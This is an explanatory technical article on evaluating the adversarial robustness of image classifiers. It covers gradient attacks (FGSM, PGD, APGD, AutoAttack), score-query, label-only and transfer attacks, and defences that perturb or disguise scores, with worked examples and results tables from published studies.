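$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1, −1 or 0, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were linear in the pixels, no other allowed change would raise it more. FGSM computes only one gradient, so it is fast enough to use during training.

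Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and computes a new gradient before each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y))\big)$$

where α is the step size and Π returns the point to the allowed region. A full run goes as follows:

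1. Start at a random point within ε of the clean input.
2. Compute the gradient there and move every pixel by α along its sign.
3. Project the result. For the maximum norm, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value, and then to the valid range of pixel values.
4. Check whether the classifier is now wrong, and save the point if its loss is the highest so far.
5. Repeat from the second step until the budget of steps runs out, then return the best point found.

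### Why one large step can miss

Suppose that an input has only two features, a and b. Both are 0 before the attack, and each may change by up to ε = 1. The classifier's margin is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, and here it is

$$m(a,b)=0.4-a-b+2ab$$

The attack succeeds when the margin m is negative, so it moves against the gradient of m, which is (−1 + 2b, −1 + 2a). At (0, 0) the gradient is (−1, −1), so the attack should increase both features. FGSM raises both by 1 and reaches (1, 1), where the margin is 0.4 − 1 − 1 + 2 = 0.4, so it fails. PGD with a step size of 0.25 first reaches (0.25, 0.25), where the margin is 0.025. Both components of the gradient are still negative there, so the second step increases both features again and reaches (0.5, 0.5), where the margin is −0.1 and the attack succeeds.

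Both attacks moved along the same diagonal, where the margin is negative only between about 0.28 and 0.72. FGSM stepped past that range. The 2ab term, which raises the margin again, has no effect on the gradient at the starting point, so FGSM's step didn't reflect that term.

Many real networks are piecewise linear, so the gradient at an input describes them exactly only in a small region around it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributed adversarial examples to networks behaving almost linearly near each input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption by computing exactly where a network changes from one linear piece to the next along a line. Clean inputs and their FGSM versions lay on different pieces, and the network was significantly less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. FGSM still fools most undefended networks,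 but the single gradient it uses can become inaccurate well before the end of the step.

The example also shows the use of a random start. At (0.5, 0.5) the gradient is exactly zero, so a third step from there goes nowhere, although the margin at the corner (1, −1) is −1.6. If PGD starts at (0.1, −0.1) instead, steps of 0.25 take it to that corner:

| Step | Point (a, b) | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.10, −0.10) | 0.380 |
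| 1 | (0.35, 0.15) | 0.005 |
| 2 | (0.60, 0.40) | −0.120 |
| 3 | (0.85, 0.15) | −0.345 |
| 4 | (1.00, −0.10) | −0.700 |
| 8 | (1.00, −1.00) | −1.600 |

The gradient for b changes sign after the second step, so the attack changes direction. The fourth step would take a to 1.10, so the projection sets it back to 1.

Saving the best point matters when the step size makes the attack jump back and forth. With steps of 0.4 from (0, 0), the attack reaches (0.4, 0.4), where the margin is −0.08, then (0.8, 0.8), where it is +0.08. It alternates between these two points for as long as it runs. An evaluator who checks only the last point after an even number of steps will record a failure, although the attack succeeded on its first step.

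### Step size and number of steps

T steps of size α can move a pixel by at most T × α. An attack that starts at the clean input can reach the edge of the allowed region only if T × α is at least ε. After a random start, T × α should be at least 2ε, because the attack may start near one edge and the misclassified input may be near the opposite one. At exactly 2ε, an attack that has to cross the whole region has no steps left for changing direction.

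Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, attacked networks that steer robots on a shared grid. The PGD attack took K steps of 2ε/K from one random start. Those steps add up to 2ε, the width of the allowed region, so the attack could cross the region only if every step went the same way. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, attacked an image classifier with 20 steps of ε/4. Those add up to 5ε, two and a half times the width, so the attack could change direction along the way and still cross the region.

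Large steps explore the region quickly but can skip over misclassified points. In the two-feature example, PGD with steps of 0.75 alternates between (0, 0) and (0.75, 0.75), and the margin never falls below 0.025. Small steps follow the loss more closely, but the attack may run out of steps before it reaches a misclassified point. Ten steps of 0.01 from (0, 0) end at (0.1, 0.1), where the margin is 0.22.

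Extra steps can't weaken an attack that saves its best point; they only add computation. Evaluators usually increase the number of steps until accuracy under attack stops falling, but a large number doesn't guarantee a strong attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD for 1,000 steps on four well-known robust networks, with seven step sizes from 2ε down to ε/100. PGD's loss tended to level off below the value that a better-controlled attack reached. A paper that reports "PGD with 1,000 steps" may therefore have used a weaker attack than one that reports 100.

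### A study in which PGD looked weaker than FGSM

PGD with one step of size ε from the clean input is the same attack as FGSM, so PGD with well-chosen settings should be at least as strong. If PGD turns out weaker, that suggests a mistake. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) reports weaker results for PGD than for FGSM on small neural networks for security data. One of these networks classified network traffic records from the UNSW-NB15 dataset as attacks or normal use. The researchers scaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1. They scored each attack by the network's average accuracy as ε, the largest allowed change, rose from 0 to 0.30, so a lower score means a stronger attack.

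PGD with ten steps of 0.01 left an average accuracy of 76.1%, compared with 71.3% for FGSM. Rajhans and Khawarev then repeated PGD with other step sizes, always with ten steps. The table also shows the furthest each version could move a feature from its original value, and how many of the study's nine non-zero budgets exceeded that distance.

| Step size | Furthest reach | Budgets out of reach | Average accuracy under PGD |
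|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 8 of 9 | 77.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 6 of 9 | 76.1% |
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 3 of 9 | 72.4% |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | none | 67.9% |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | none | 67.4% |

PGD became stronger than FGSM at the smallest tested step size that let it reach the limit of every budget. With steps of 0.01, PGD could use only 0.10 of a 0.30 budget, while FGSM used all of it. These results come from single runs, but accuracy fell with every increase in step size, as expected if short steps were limiting the attack.

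Ten steps of 0.01 add up to 0.10, a third of the budget at ε = 0.30, so PGD fell short of FGSM's point at the large budgets. It could reach that point at the small ones, because when a step overshoots, the projection puts the feature exactly on the edge. Rajhans and Khawarev argue the reverse, that the ten steps add up to the full budget at ε = 0.30, while at small budgets they overshoot and the projection stops PGD from reaching the edge. They also describe the problem as specific to normalised tabular data, although the same arithmetic applies to photographs.

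One recommendation is to set the step size for each budget to ε divided by the number of steps. With 10 steps, this gives 0.03 at ε = 0.30, which is better than a fixed 0.01, but the attack would reach the edge of the allowed perturbation range only if it never changed direction. The results in the accompanying table support a larger step size.

### Restarts

A single run of PGD may miss an adversarial example that exists, so evaluators often repeat it from several random starts and count an image as broken if any run succeeds. If each run breaks a particular image with probability 0.1, at least one of ten independent runs breaks it with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Averaging accuracy over the runs would overstate robustness, because the attacker needs only one success per image.

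Restarts help more against some defences than others. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, on ordinary networks and on networks adversarially trained against PGD. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, but their losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. On such networks, a few restarts reach nearly as high a loss as thousands.

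The researchers conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would find much better points than PGD, so a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. They acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss could exist. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their network. They reported 47.04% accuracy under attack for the CIFAR-10 version they released, and three years later Croce and Hein's much more varied set of attacks lowered this to 44.04%. The conjecture doesn't extend to defences that mask their gradients, where PGD can miss nearly every adversarial example.

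### The choice of loss

Most evaluators start with cross-entropy, the loss that developers normally use for training. If z_i is the classifier's raw score for class i and p_i the probability it assigns to that class, the gradient of the cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}=\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i-\nabla_x z_y\big)$$

The sum runs over the wrong classes only. When the classifier gives the correct class a probability close to 1, the wrong classes all have probabilities close to 0, so the gradient nearly vanishes. If the correct class scores more than about 104 points above all the others, 32-bit arithmetic rounds their probabilities to zero and the gradient is exactly zero. A developer could cause this by multiplying every score by 1,000, which would not change the classifier's answers or make it more robust.

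Croce and Hein found that nearly every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero in a published CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues. The network classified 81.30% of clean images correctly, and an attack using the cross-entropy loss lowered its accuracy only to 79.67%. Dividing the scores by a constant before computing the loss made PGD far more effective.

A margin loss avoids the problem by using the scores directly:

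$$L_{\mathrm{margin}}=-z_y+\max_{i\neq y}z_i$$

It is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong, and its gradient doesn't shrink as the classifier becomes more confident. It still grows and shrinks with the scale of the scores, so an extreme scale could in principle cause trouble. Croce and Hein therefore divide the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎, and call the result the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

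$$L_{\mathrm{DLR}}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Any constant that multiplies all the scores cancels out. The formula requires at least three classes, so it can't be used against a malware detector with only two, "malicious" and "harmless".

Across the defences tested, attacks using the plain margin loss left accuracy up to 21 percentage points higher than attacks using DLR, and never more than 5 points lower. Cross-entropy worked best against defences with random components. It is safest to run the attack once with cross-entropy and once with a margin loss, and to count an image as broken if either run succeeds.

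### Targeted attacks as a search method

The evaluator's goal is usually untargeted, since any wrong label counts as an error, but targeted attacks can still be a good way to reach it. An untargeted margin loss always uses the wrong class that currently has the highest score, and the attack may never get the model to predict that class. A targeted attack uses one wrong class for the whole run, and the evaluator repeats it for several classes.

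Croce and Hein compared untargeted and targeted attacks using their DLR loss. The untargeted attack had five random restarts, and the targeted attack had one run for each of nine wrong classes. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes. For datasets with more, they used the nine that scored highest on the clean image. On photographs, the targeted attack gave lower accuracy for 35 of 36 networks. The largest difference was 12.48 percentage points, on a defence with 48.41% accuracy under the untargeted attack and 35.93% under the targeted one. Part of the gain may come from having nine runs instead of five.

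On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, untargeted attacks did slightly better on most networks, by at most 1.41 points. Targeted attacks were therefore at worst slightly less effective, and sometimes much more effective. Their main disadvantage is that they need another run for every target.

### Reading loss and accuracy curves

A plot of the loss at each step shows whether the settings are reasonable. On a network that is vulnerable to gradient attacks, the loss rises quickly and then levels off. If the loss is still rising at the last step, the attack needs more or larger steps. A sawtooth curve means the steps are too large. If the curve is flat from the beginning on images that the classifier still gets right, the gradient is probably zero or useless, and the evaluator should try another loss before concluding that the defence works.

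A curve that levels off doesn't prove that the attack has found the worst input, as Croce and Hein's 1,000-step runs show. Drawing curves for several step sizes on the same axes helps. If one levels off well above the others, the attacks that produced the lower curves were stuck.

The average loss can also keep rising after the attack has stopped causing new misclassifications, because the classifier becomes more confident in its existing errors. A second plot should therefore show the share of images that the classifier has classified correctly at every step so far, which can never rise. If this curve has been flat for the last half of the run, more steps of the same kind probably won't help. If it is still falling, the final value is too high to report as the defence's robust accuracy.

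Durgule recorded the number of steps to failure, meaning the step at which the classifier first gives a wrong label. The experiments used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes, and a network with only two convolutional layers. One copy had ordinary training, and two had adversarial training with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. The table gives their accuracy under PGD with three restarts.

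| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 0.1 | Accuracy at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

For each network, Durgule then followed single runs at ε = 0.1 on 3,000 images that the network classified correctly before the attack. The ordinary network mostly failed at the first step. The network trained at 0.1 had failures spread over many steps, and the network trained at 0.2 withstood the whole attack on many images. Even so, the average losses of the two adversarially trained networks ended close together, at 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule concludes that the number of steps to failure separates strong networks from weak ones, while loss curves can look alike for very different networks.

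The first half of that conclusion is plausible, since steps to failure record errors directly, but the evidence for the second half is weak. Durgule contrasts the similar loss curves with a 60-point gap in accuracy, but the curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1 and the gap from attacks at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.1 the two networks' accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so one would expect similar losses. About 85% and 89% of their correctly classified images survive at that budget, so their steps to failure can't differ much either. Durgule plots the distribution of steps to failure without giving counts, and says that results from one dataset and one small network may not hold elsewhere.

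The same recordings also help in choosing between one step and many. Durgule compared the directions of successive gradients by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. At the first step, it averaged 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. FGSM uses only the first gradient, which on the second network is a poor predictor of the next one's direction.

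### Automatic step sizes

Choosing a step size by hand takes time, and a developer who wants a defence to look good has little reason to choose well. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD (APGD) adjusts the step size during the attack, so the evaluator sets only the number of steps. APGD starts with a step of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole region of allowed perturbations, and halves it when progress stops.

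APGD can halve its step size only at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps, these fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, which leaves a long early period for exploration and allows more frequent adjustments later. APGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size stayed the same at the previous checkpoint and the best loss hasn't improved since. After halving, it returns to the best point found so far and searches around it with the smaller steps.

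APGD also adds momentum by combining 75% of the new gradient step with 25% of the previous move. This smooths the path while the steps are large. In the two-feature example, halving FGSM's failed step would have been enough, because a single step of 0.5 lands on (0.5, 0.5).

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum and with three step sizes, on 43 networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. It was beaten mostly on defences that masked their gradients, where a constant step of 2ε worked best. The next table gives the networks' average accuracy under APGD and under the version of PGD that was most often the strongest.

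| Loss | PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Automatic step sizes lowered the average by one or two points compared with a sensible fixed step. Replacing cross-entropy with either of the other losses lowered it by more than four points. An evaluator with little time should therefore try a second loss before fine-tuning the step size. APGD's automatic step size also protects against a badly chosen step, such as the 0.01 in the network-traffic study.

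### AutoAttack

AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein designed to run without any tuning:

- APGD on the cross-entropy, untargeted, with one run of 100 steps.
- APGD on a targeted version of DLR, with 100 steps for each of nine target classes.
- FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the label, also with nine targets and 100 steps each.
- Square Attack, which uses only the classifier's scores, with 5,000 queries.

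An image counts as correct only if the defence classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The attacks work in different ways, so a defence that disrupts one may not disrupt the others. The table shows this for five CIFAR-10 defences, labelled with their researchers' names, at a perturbation budget of about 8/255. The attack columns give the share of images that each defence still classified correctly.

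| Defence | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
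| Chan and colleagues | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

Three of the four attacks give nearly the same accuracy on the adversarially trained network in the first row, while Square Attack is weaker. In the third row, an evaluator who ran only the cross-entropy attack would have reported 89.48% robust accuracy for a defence whose true robust accuracy was zero. FAB had no effect on the last defence. Targeted DLR was the most dependable single attack in the study, and the accuracy it left was always less than 12 points above that left by the best attack.

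Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components, taken from recent conference papers. For 48 of them, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper reported, by more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for 8. For the remaining network, it was 0.03 points higher. The developers of that defence had tested it with 180 restarts of 200 steps, or 36,000 gradient steps per image, while AutoAttack used at most 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries.

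AutoAttack made results from different papers easier to compare, because every defence faced the same attacks with the same settings and developers could no longer weaken a test by choosing a poor step size. But since the attacks are fixed, developers can run them repeatedly while designing a defence and may end up with something that disrupts AutoAttack without being robust. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

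### RobustBench and the limits of a standard attack

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) built *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. They fixed the datasets and perturbation budgets, with ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The maintainers ran the attack themselves instead of relying on developers' figures, and marked networks trained on extra data. At publication the site held more than 120 evaluations, and others could download more than 80 of the networks through its library.

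The leaderboard listed clean accuracy next to robust accuracy but didn't compare defences at equal clean accuracy, so readers have to adjust for the difference themselves. Among the CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at ε = 8/255, clean accuracy ranged from 78.91% to 93.79%, which means the networks misclassified about 6% to 21% of clean inputs.

RobustBench also excluded three kinds of defence because its maintainers did not trust a standard attack to measure them:

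- Defences whose gradients are generally zero, for example because they round the input to a few levels. Gradient attacks then have nothing to follow, and the evaluator needs a substitute gradient such as BPDA.
- Defences with random components, which make gradients noisy.
- Defences that solve an optimisation problem for each input before classifying it, which makes gradients very expensive or difficult to compute.

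AutoAttack can be adapted to randomised defences to some extent. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step (EOT) and dropped FAB, whose adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a small random change undoes them. They measured lower accuracy than the original papers reported on all nine randomised models they tested, and the gap was more than 10 points on seven. The RobustBench team still left such defences out of the benchmark because Tramèr and colleagues had shown that averaging gradients isn't always enough.

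A defence can meet all three conditions and still receive too high a score. Square Attack lowered the accuracy of the defence by Xiao and colleagues to more than 10 points below the level the gradient attacks had reached. An attack that doesn't use gradients should not beat attacks that do, so this gap suggests gradient masking. RobustBench raised a warning in such cases. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack 30 times instead of once, and accuracy dropped from 18.50% to 7.40%.

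Whether a standard attack is enough also depends on the claim. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) used PGD, AutoAttack and an older attack to test image models with differential attention, a modified attention mechanism. They left out attacks tailored to the model to isolate the effect of the mechanism. With a single layer, differential attention was easier to attack than ordinary attention, and standard attacks are enough to establish this because every success is a real error. With more layers and a budget of 1/255, the attacks succeeded less often than on ordinary models. The deeper models could be more robust, or the standard attacks could work less well on them. Only attacks designed for differential attention could show which explanation is right.

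## Running attacks that only query the model's scores

Attacks that use only the model's scores belong in a white-box evaluation as a check on the gradient attacks, even though the evaluator can compute gradients. Some defences mask their gradients, which doesn't affect an attack that never computes them. The evaluator runs the defended system on their own computer, so only computing time limits the number of queries.

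Evaluators also use query attacks to test the narrower claim that a system withstands attackers who can't see its weights. The maximum number of queries is then part of the threat model.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

Suppose a model's score equals a feature x, so its slope is 1, and the developer rounds the score to the nearest 0.01. The gradient of the rounded score is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined, so PGD cannot use it to choose a step. An attacker can still estimate the slope by comparing the scores 0.05 above and below a point. For x = 0.302, the rounded score is 0.35 at 0.352 and 0.25 at 0.252. Dividing the difference of 0.10 by the distance of 0.10 gives the correct slope of 1.

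The two points have to be far enough apart. At 0.001 on either side, they lie on the same stair four times out of five, which gives an estimated slope of 0, and otherwise the estimate is 5. If the points are too far apart, the estimate misses real bends in the score. Tramèr and colleagues use a similar example, an undefended network with very finely rounded scores, to show that gradient attacks aren't always stronger than query attacks.

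Measuring every feature separately is expensive. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so two queries for each would cost 6,144 queries for one gradient. The paired finite-difference estimator changes all the values at once, in n random directions:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{2\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[L(x+\sigma u_i)-L(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

The entries of each uᵢ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ sets the distance between the points. Each bracket is the change in the loss along one direction, and the sum gives more weight to directions in which the loss changes more. The attacker then uses ĝ in place of the gradient in PGD.

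Each direction takes two queries, so a step with n directions takes 2n. With n = 50, a step takes 100 queries, and a budget of 10,000 queries allows 100 steps. If the attacker uses one more query per step to check the new label, the budget allows 99 steps.

Comparing each L(x + σuᵢ) with L(x) instead takes only n + 1 queries, but curvature in the loss distorts the estimate more. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) show in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* that the average of this estimate over random directions is the gradient of a smoothed loss, in which each point takes the average value of its neighbourhood. The same holds for the paired version, and in both cases the smoothing removes the stairs.

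The estimates are noisy. If the loss is roughly linear around a CIFAR-10 image, an estimate from 50 directions has a cosine similarity of only about 0.13 with the true gradient. Steps along the estimate still raise the loss on average, but much more slowly than steps along the gradient.

### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, did without gradient estimates altogether. Their attack makes a random change to the image and keeps it if the scores improve. For an ℓ∞ budget of ε it works as follows:

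1. Start from a version of the image whose pixels already differ from the original by the full ε.
2. Take the side length of a square from a fixed schedule, which starts large and shrinks as the attack goes on.
3. Put the square at a random position and set the pixels inside it to ε above or below their original values, with a random sign for each colour channel.
4. Query the model and compute the margin.
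5. Keep the change if the margin is lower than before. Otherwise, undo it.
6. Repeat from the second step until the margin is negative or the queries run out.

Each attempt uses one query, so 10,000 queries allow about 10,000 attempts, compared with 100 steps of the paired estimator. According to *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022), the attack uses squares because convolutional networks process images with filters that cover small patches.

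The earlier two-feature comparison of FGSM and PGD shows why staying at the full budget can help. FGSM ended at (1, 1), where the margin is 0.4. Changing only the second feature from 1 to −1 lowers the margin to −1.6, and a random search needs few attempts to find that change. However, because Square Attack stays at the full budget, it can miss errors that occur only at smaller changes.

On ImageNet networks, Andriushchenko and colleagues' Square Attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than the best earlier ℓ∞ attack. Gradient masking doesn't affect it, as they say, but it still needs informative scores. If a service rounds its scores to one decimal place, most squares leave the margin unchanged and the attacker can't tell which ones helped. The attack also relies on neighbouring input values being related, so testing a malware detector requires a different kind of random change.

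### Label-only and transfer attacks

If a service returns only its top label, the attacker can't measure small improvements. Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Gap*, describe how most label-only attacks work without scores. The attacker starts with a heavily altered image that the model misclassifies and blends it with the original, using a binary search to find the point where the label changes. The attacker then queries around that point to estimate which way the boundary runs, moves along it towards the original, searches again, and repeats until the change fits the perturbation budget.

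Transfer attacks need no queries to the target during the search. The attacker trains or downloads a substitute model, runs a gradient attack on it, and submits the resulting images to the target. This works only if the two models make similar mistakes. Tramèr and colleagues note that using the same architecture isn't enough, because networks trained from different random starting weights can differ greatly internally. They say the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so failed transfer attacks are little evidence for a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less.

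| Attack | What the attacker needs | Queries to the target | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired finite differences | Scores | 2n per step | Noisy estimates on large inputs |
| Square Attack | Scores | 1 per attempt | Misleading or coarse scores |
| Label-only | The top label | Usually more than with scores | Random answers near the boundary |
| Transfer | A similar model, or data to train one | None during the search | Differences between the models |

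An older paper by Dong, Fu and colleagues, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, ran gradient, transfer and score-query attacks on the same CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255, with up to 20,000 queries per image for the score-query attacks. The next table shows the lowest accuracy under any single attack of each kind. ADP is an ensemble whose members learn to give different predictions, and RSE adds random noise inside the network.

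| Defence | Clean | Gradient attacks | Transfer attacks | Score-query attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 0.0% | 70.3% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 87.3% | 48.3% | 70.0% | 48.6% |
| JPEG compression | 80.9% | 3.1% | 58.9% | 0.0% |
| ADP | 94.1% | 12.2% | 70.4% | 2.4% |
| RSE | 86.1% | 23.5% | 59.8% | 48.6% |

An evaluation needs both score attacks and gradient attacks, because which works better depends on the defence. On the adversarially trained network, the best score attack did almost as well as the best gradient attack. On JPEG compression and ADP it did better, even though the researchers gave the gradient attacks an approximate gradient where the true one was unavailable. But two of the three score attacks did poorly against RSE, which uses random noise. They left it with about 79% accuracy, so an evaluator who ran only those two would have thought it the most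 robust network in the table.

The transfer attacks left even the undefended network with 70.3% accuracy. Dong and colleagues generated the attack images on an adversarially trained substitute because images made on weaker networks rarely fool robust ones. Images from a substitute more like the undefended network would probably have fooled it more often.

### Breaking k-winners-take-all

In 2020, Xiao and colleagues published a defence that spoils gradients on purpose, the one on which Square Attack did so much better than the gradient attacks in AutoAttack. Most image networks pass on every positive output of a layer and set the negative ones to zero. This defence instead uses a function called k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the k largest outputs. In the version with the best reported results, k is a tenth of the layer's outputs, so a layer with 1,000 outputs passes on 100.

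A tiny change to the image can push the 101st-largest output above the 100th. It then replaces that output, which may cause similar switches in later layers. The loss therefore consists of small plateaus with jumps between them. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the margin along a random direction and found such jumps within a 0.1% change to the input. The gradient gives the slope of the current plateau, so it is little help in predicting the loss beyond the next jump.

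Xiao and colleagues reported 13.1% accuracy under attack for a network with ordinary training and 50.0% for one with adversarial training, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Their gradient attacks ran for 20 to 40 steps without restarts. They also tried transfer attacks from an independently trained copy, which they considered the strongest attacks available without gradients, but they did not run any score-query or label-only attacks.

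Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated instead of rising steadily, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then estimated the loss gradient over a wider area, using 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255 at each step. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the normally trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

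At 20,000 evaluations per step, this attack needs two million evaluations for each image. The claim was about white-box attackers, who can run the network themselves, so it doesn't matter that no online service would allow that many. The result also shows that k-winners-take-all ruined the adversarial training it was combined with. Adversarial training alone leaves CIFAR-10 networks with more than 40% accuracy under attack. With k-winners-take-all, the attack used during training couldn't reliably find adversarial examples, so the network never learned to resist them.

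The paper is inconsistent about how the final attack worked. Its text describes a black-box attack that estimates gradients from finite differences. Its printed formula instead averages the network's own gradients at randomly shifted points:

$$g(x)=\frac{2}{\sigma M}\sum_{j=0}^{M/2}\big[\nabla_x L(f(x+\delta),y)+\nabla_x L(f(x-\delta),y)\big]$$

These are different attacks. For the rounded score, the average of many zero gradients is still zero, while a finite difference recovers the slope. The plateaus of k-winners-take-all aren't perfectly flat, so averaged gradients would contain some information, but they would miss the jumps. The formula may be a misprint, since dividing by σ makes sense for finite differences but not for averaged gradients, and the paper counts the result as a success for attacks without gradients. This evidence isn't conclusive, so anyone citing the result as evidence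 for score queries should first check the released code to see which attack ran.

Query attacks are worth running whatever the answer is. Croce and colleagues also defeated this defence on most images with repeated runs of Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

### Adding noise to the answers

Some developers design defences specifically against score queries. The simplest of these defences add random noise to the input, the network's internal values or the scores. Square Attack may then keep a bad change or reject a good one because the noise was larger than the real difference in score.

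An attacker can submit the same input several times and average the scores. If the system draws fresh noise each time, averaging k scores divides the noise by √k and multiplies the number of queries by k. Noise therefore slows an attack without making it impossible, and how much it helps the defence depends on the query limit.

Noise can also reduce accuracy for ordinary users. Zimmer and colleagues give the example of input noise with a standard deviation of 0.07 on CIFAR-10, which raised robust accuracy against a strong label-only attack by almost 13 points but lowered clean accuracy by almost 30. They propose adding noise only when the classifier's confidence is below a threshold. Most clean images get high confidence, while a label-only attacker has to search near the decision boundary, where confidence is low. Against the same attack, this raised robust accuracy by up to 9 points on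 CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2 points.

This defence is weaker against an attacker with gradients, who can use a private copy of the classifier without the noise to search for an image that it mislabels with high confidence. The noise then stays off when the attacker submits that image.

### Altering the scores

Other defences keep the top label but change the scores to mislead the attacker. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), published in 2022, divides the margin into intervals and, in its linear version, reverses the direction within each one. With intervals of length 6, the system reports a true margin of 5 as 1 and a true margin of 1 as 5. An attacker who keeps changes that lower the reported margin therefore makes the classifier more certain. But an attacker who knows this can try to raise the reported margin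 instead. To prevent that, a second version, AAA-sine, makes the reported margin rise in some places and fall in others as the true margin grows.

*Dashed Line Defense* shows that AAA-sine fails too. The attacker lowers the reported margin until 23 attempts in a row bring no improvement, then tries to raise it until progress stops again, and keeps alternating. On one ImageNet network, this strategy reduced accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%.

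The paper's own defence, DLD, also divides the margin into intervals of length τ but splits each into many narrow bands. If r is the distance of the true margin from the bottom of its interval, the system reports one of two values, measured from the same point:

$$\text{upper: } h\tau+(1-h)\,r\qquad\qquad \text{lower: } h\tau-h\,r$$

The bands alternate between the two formulas. With the paper's settings, τ = 6 and h = 0.3, the system reports a true margin of 4.9 as 5.23. If the next attempt lowers the true margin to 4, the reported margin drops to 0.6 and the attacker keeps the change. After that, an attempt that lowered the true margin to 3 would be reported as 3.9, and one that lowered it to 2.8 would be reported as 0.96. Both are better for the attacker, but their reported margins are higher than 0.6, so the attacker rejects them and gets stuck.

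The researchers tested DLD on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images, with up to 2,500 Square Attack queries per image and a perturbation budget of 0.05. They tried four rules for keeping a change. The table gives accuracy under attack for one network, a WideResNet.

| Rule for keeping a change | No defence | Input noise | AAA-linear | AAA-sine | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only if the margin falls | 1.6% | 46.4% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
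| Alternate between lowering and raising | 5.9% | 55.5% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| Also accept worse changes half the time | 36.4% | 52.8% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 56.7% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

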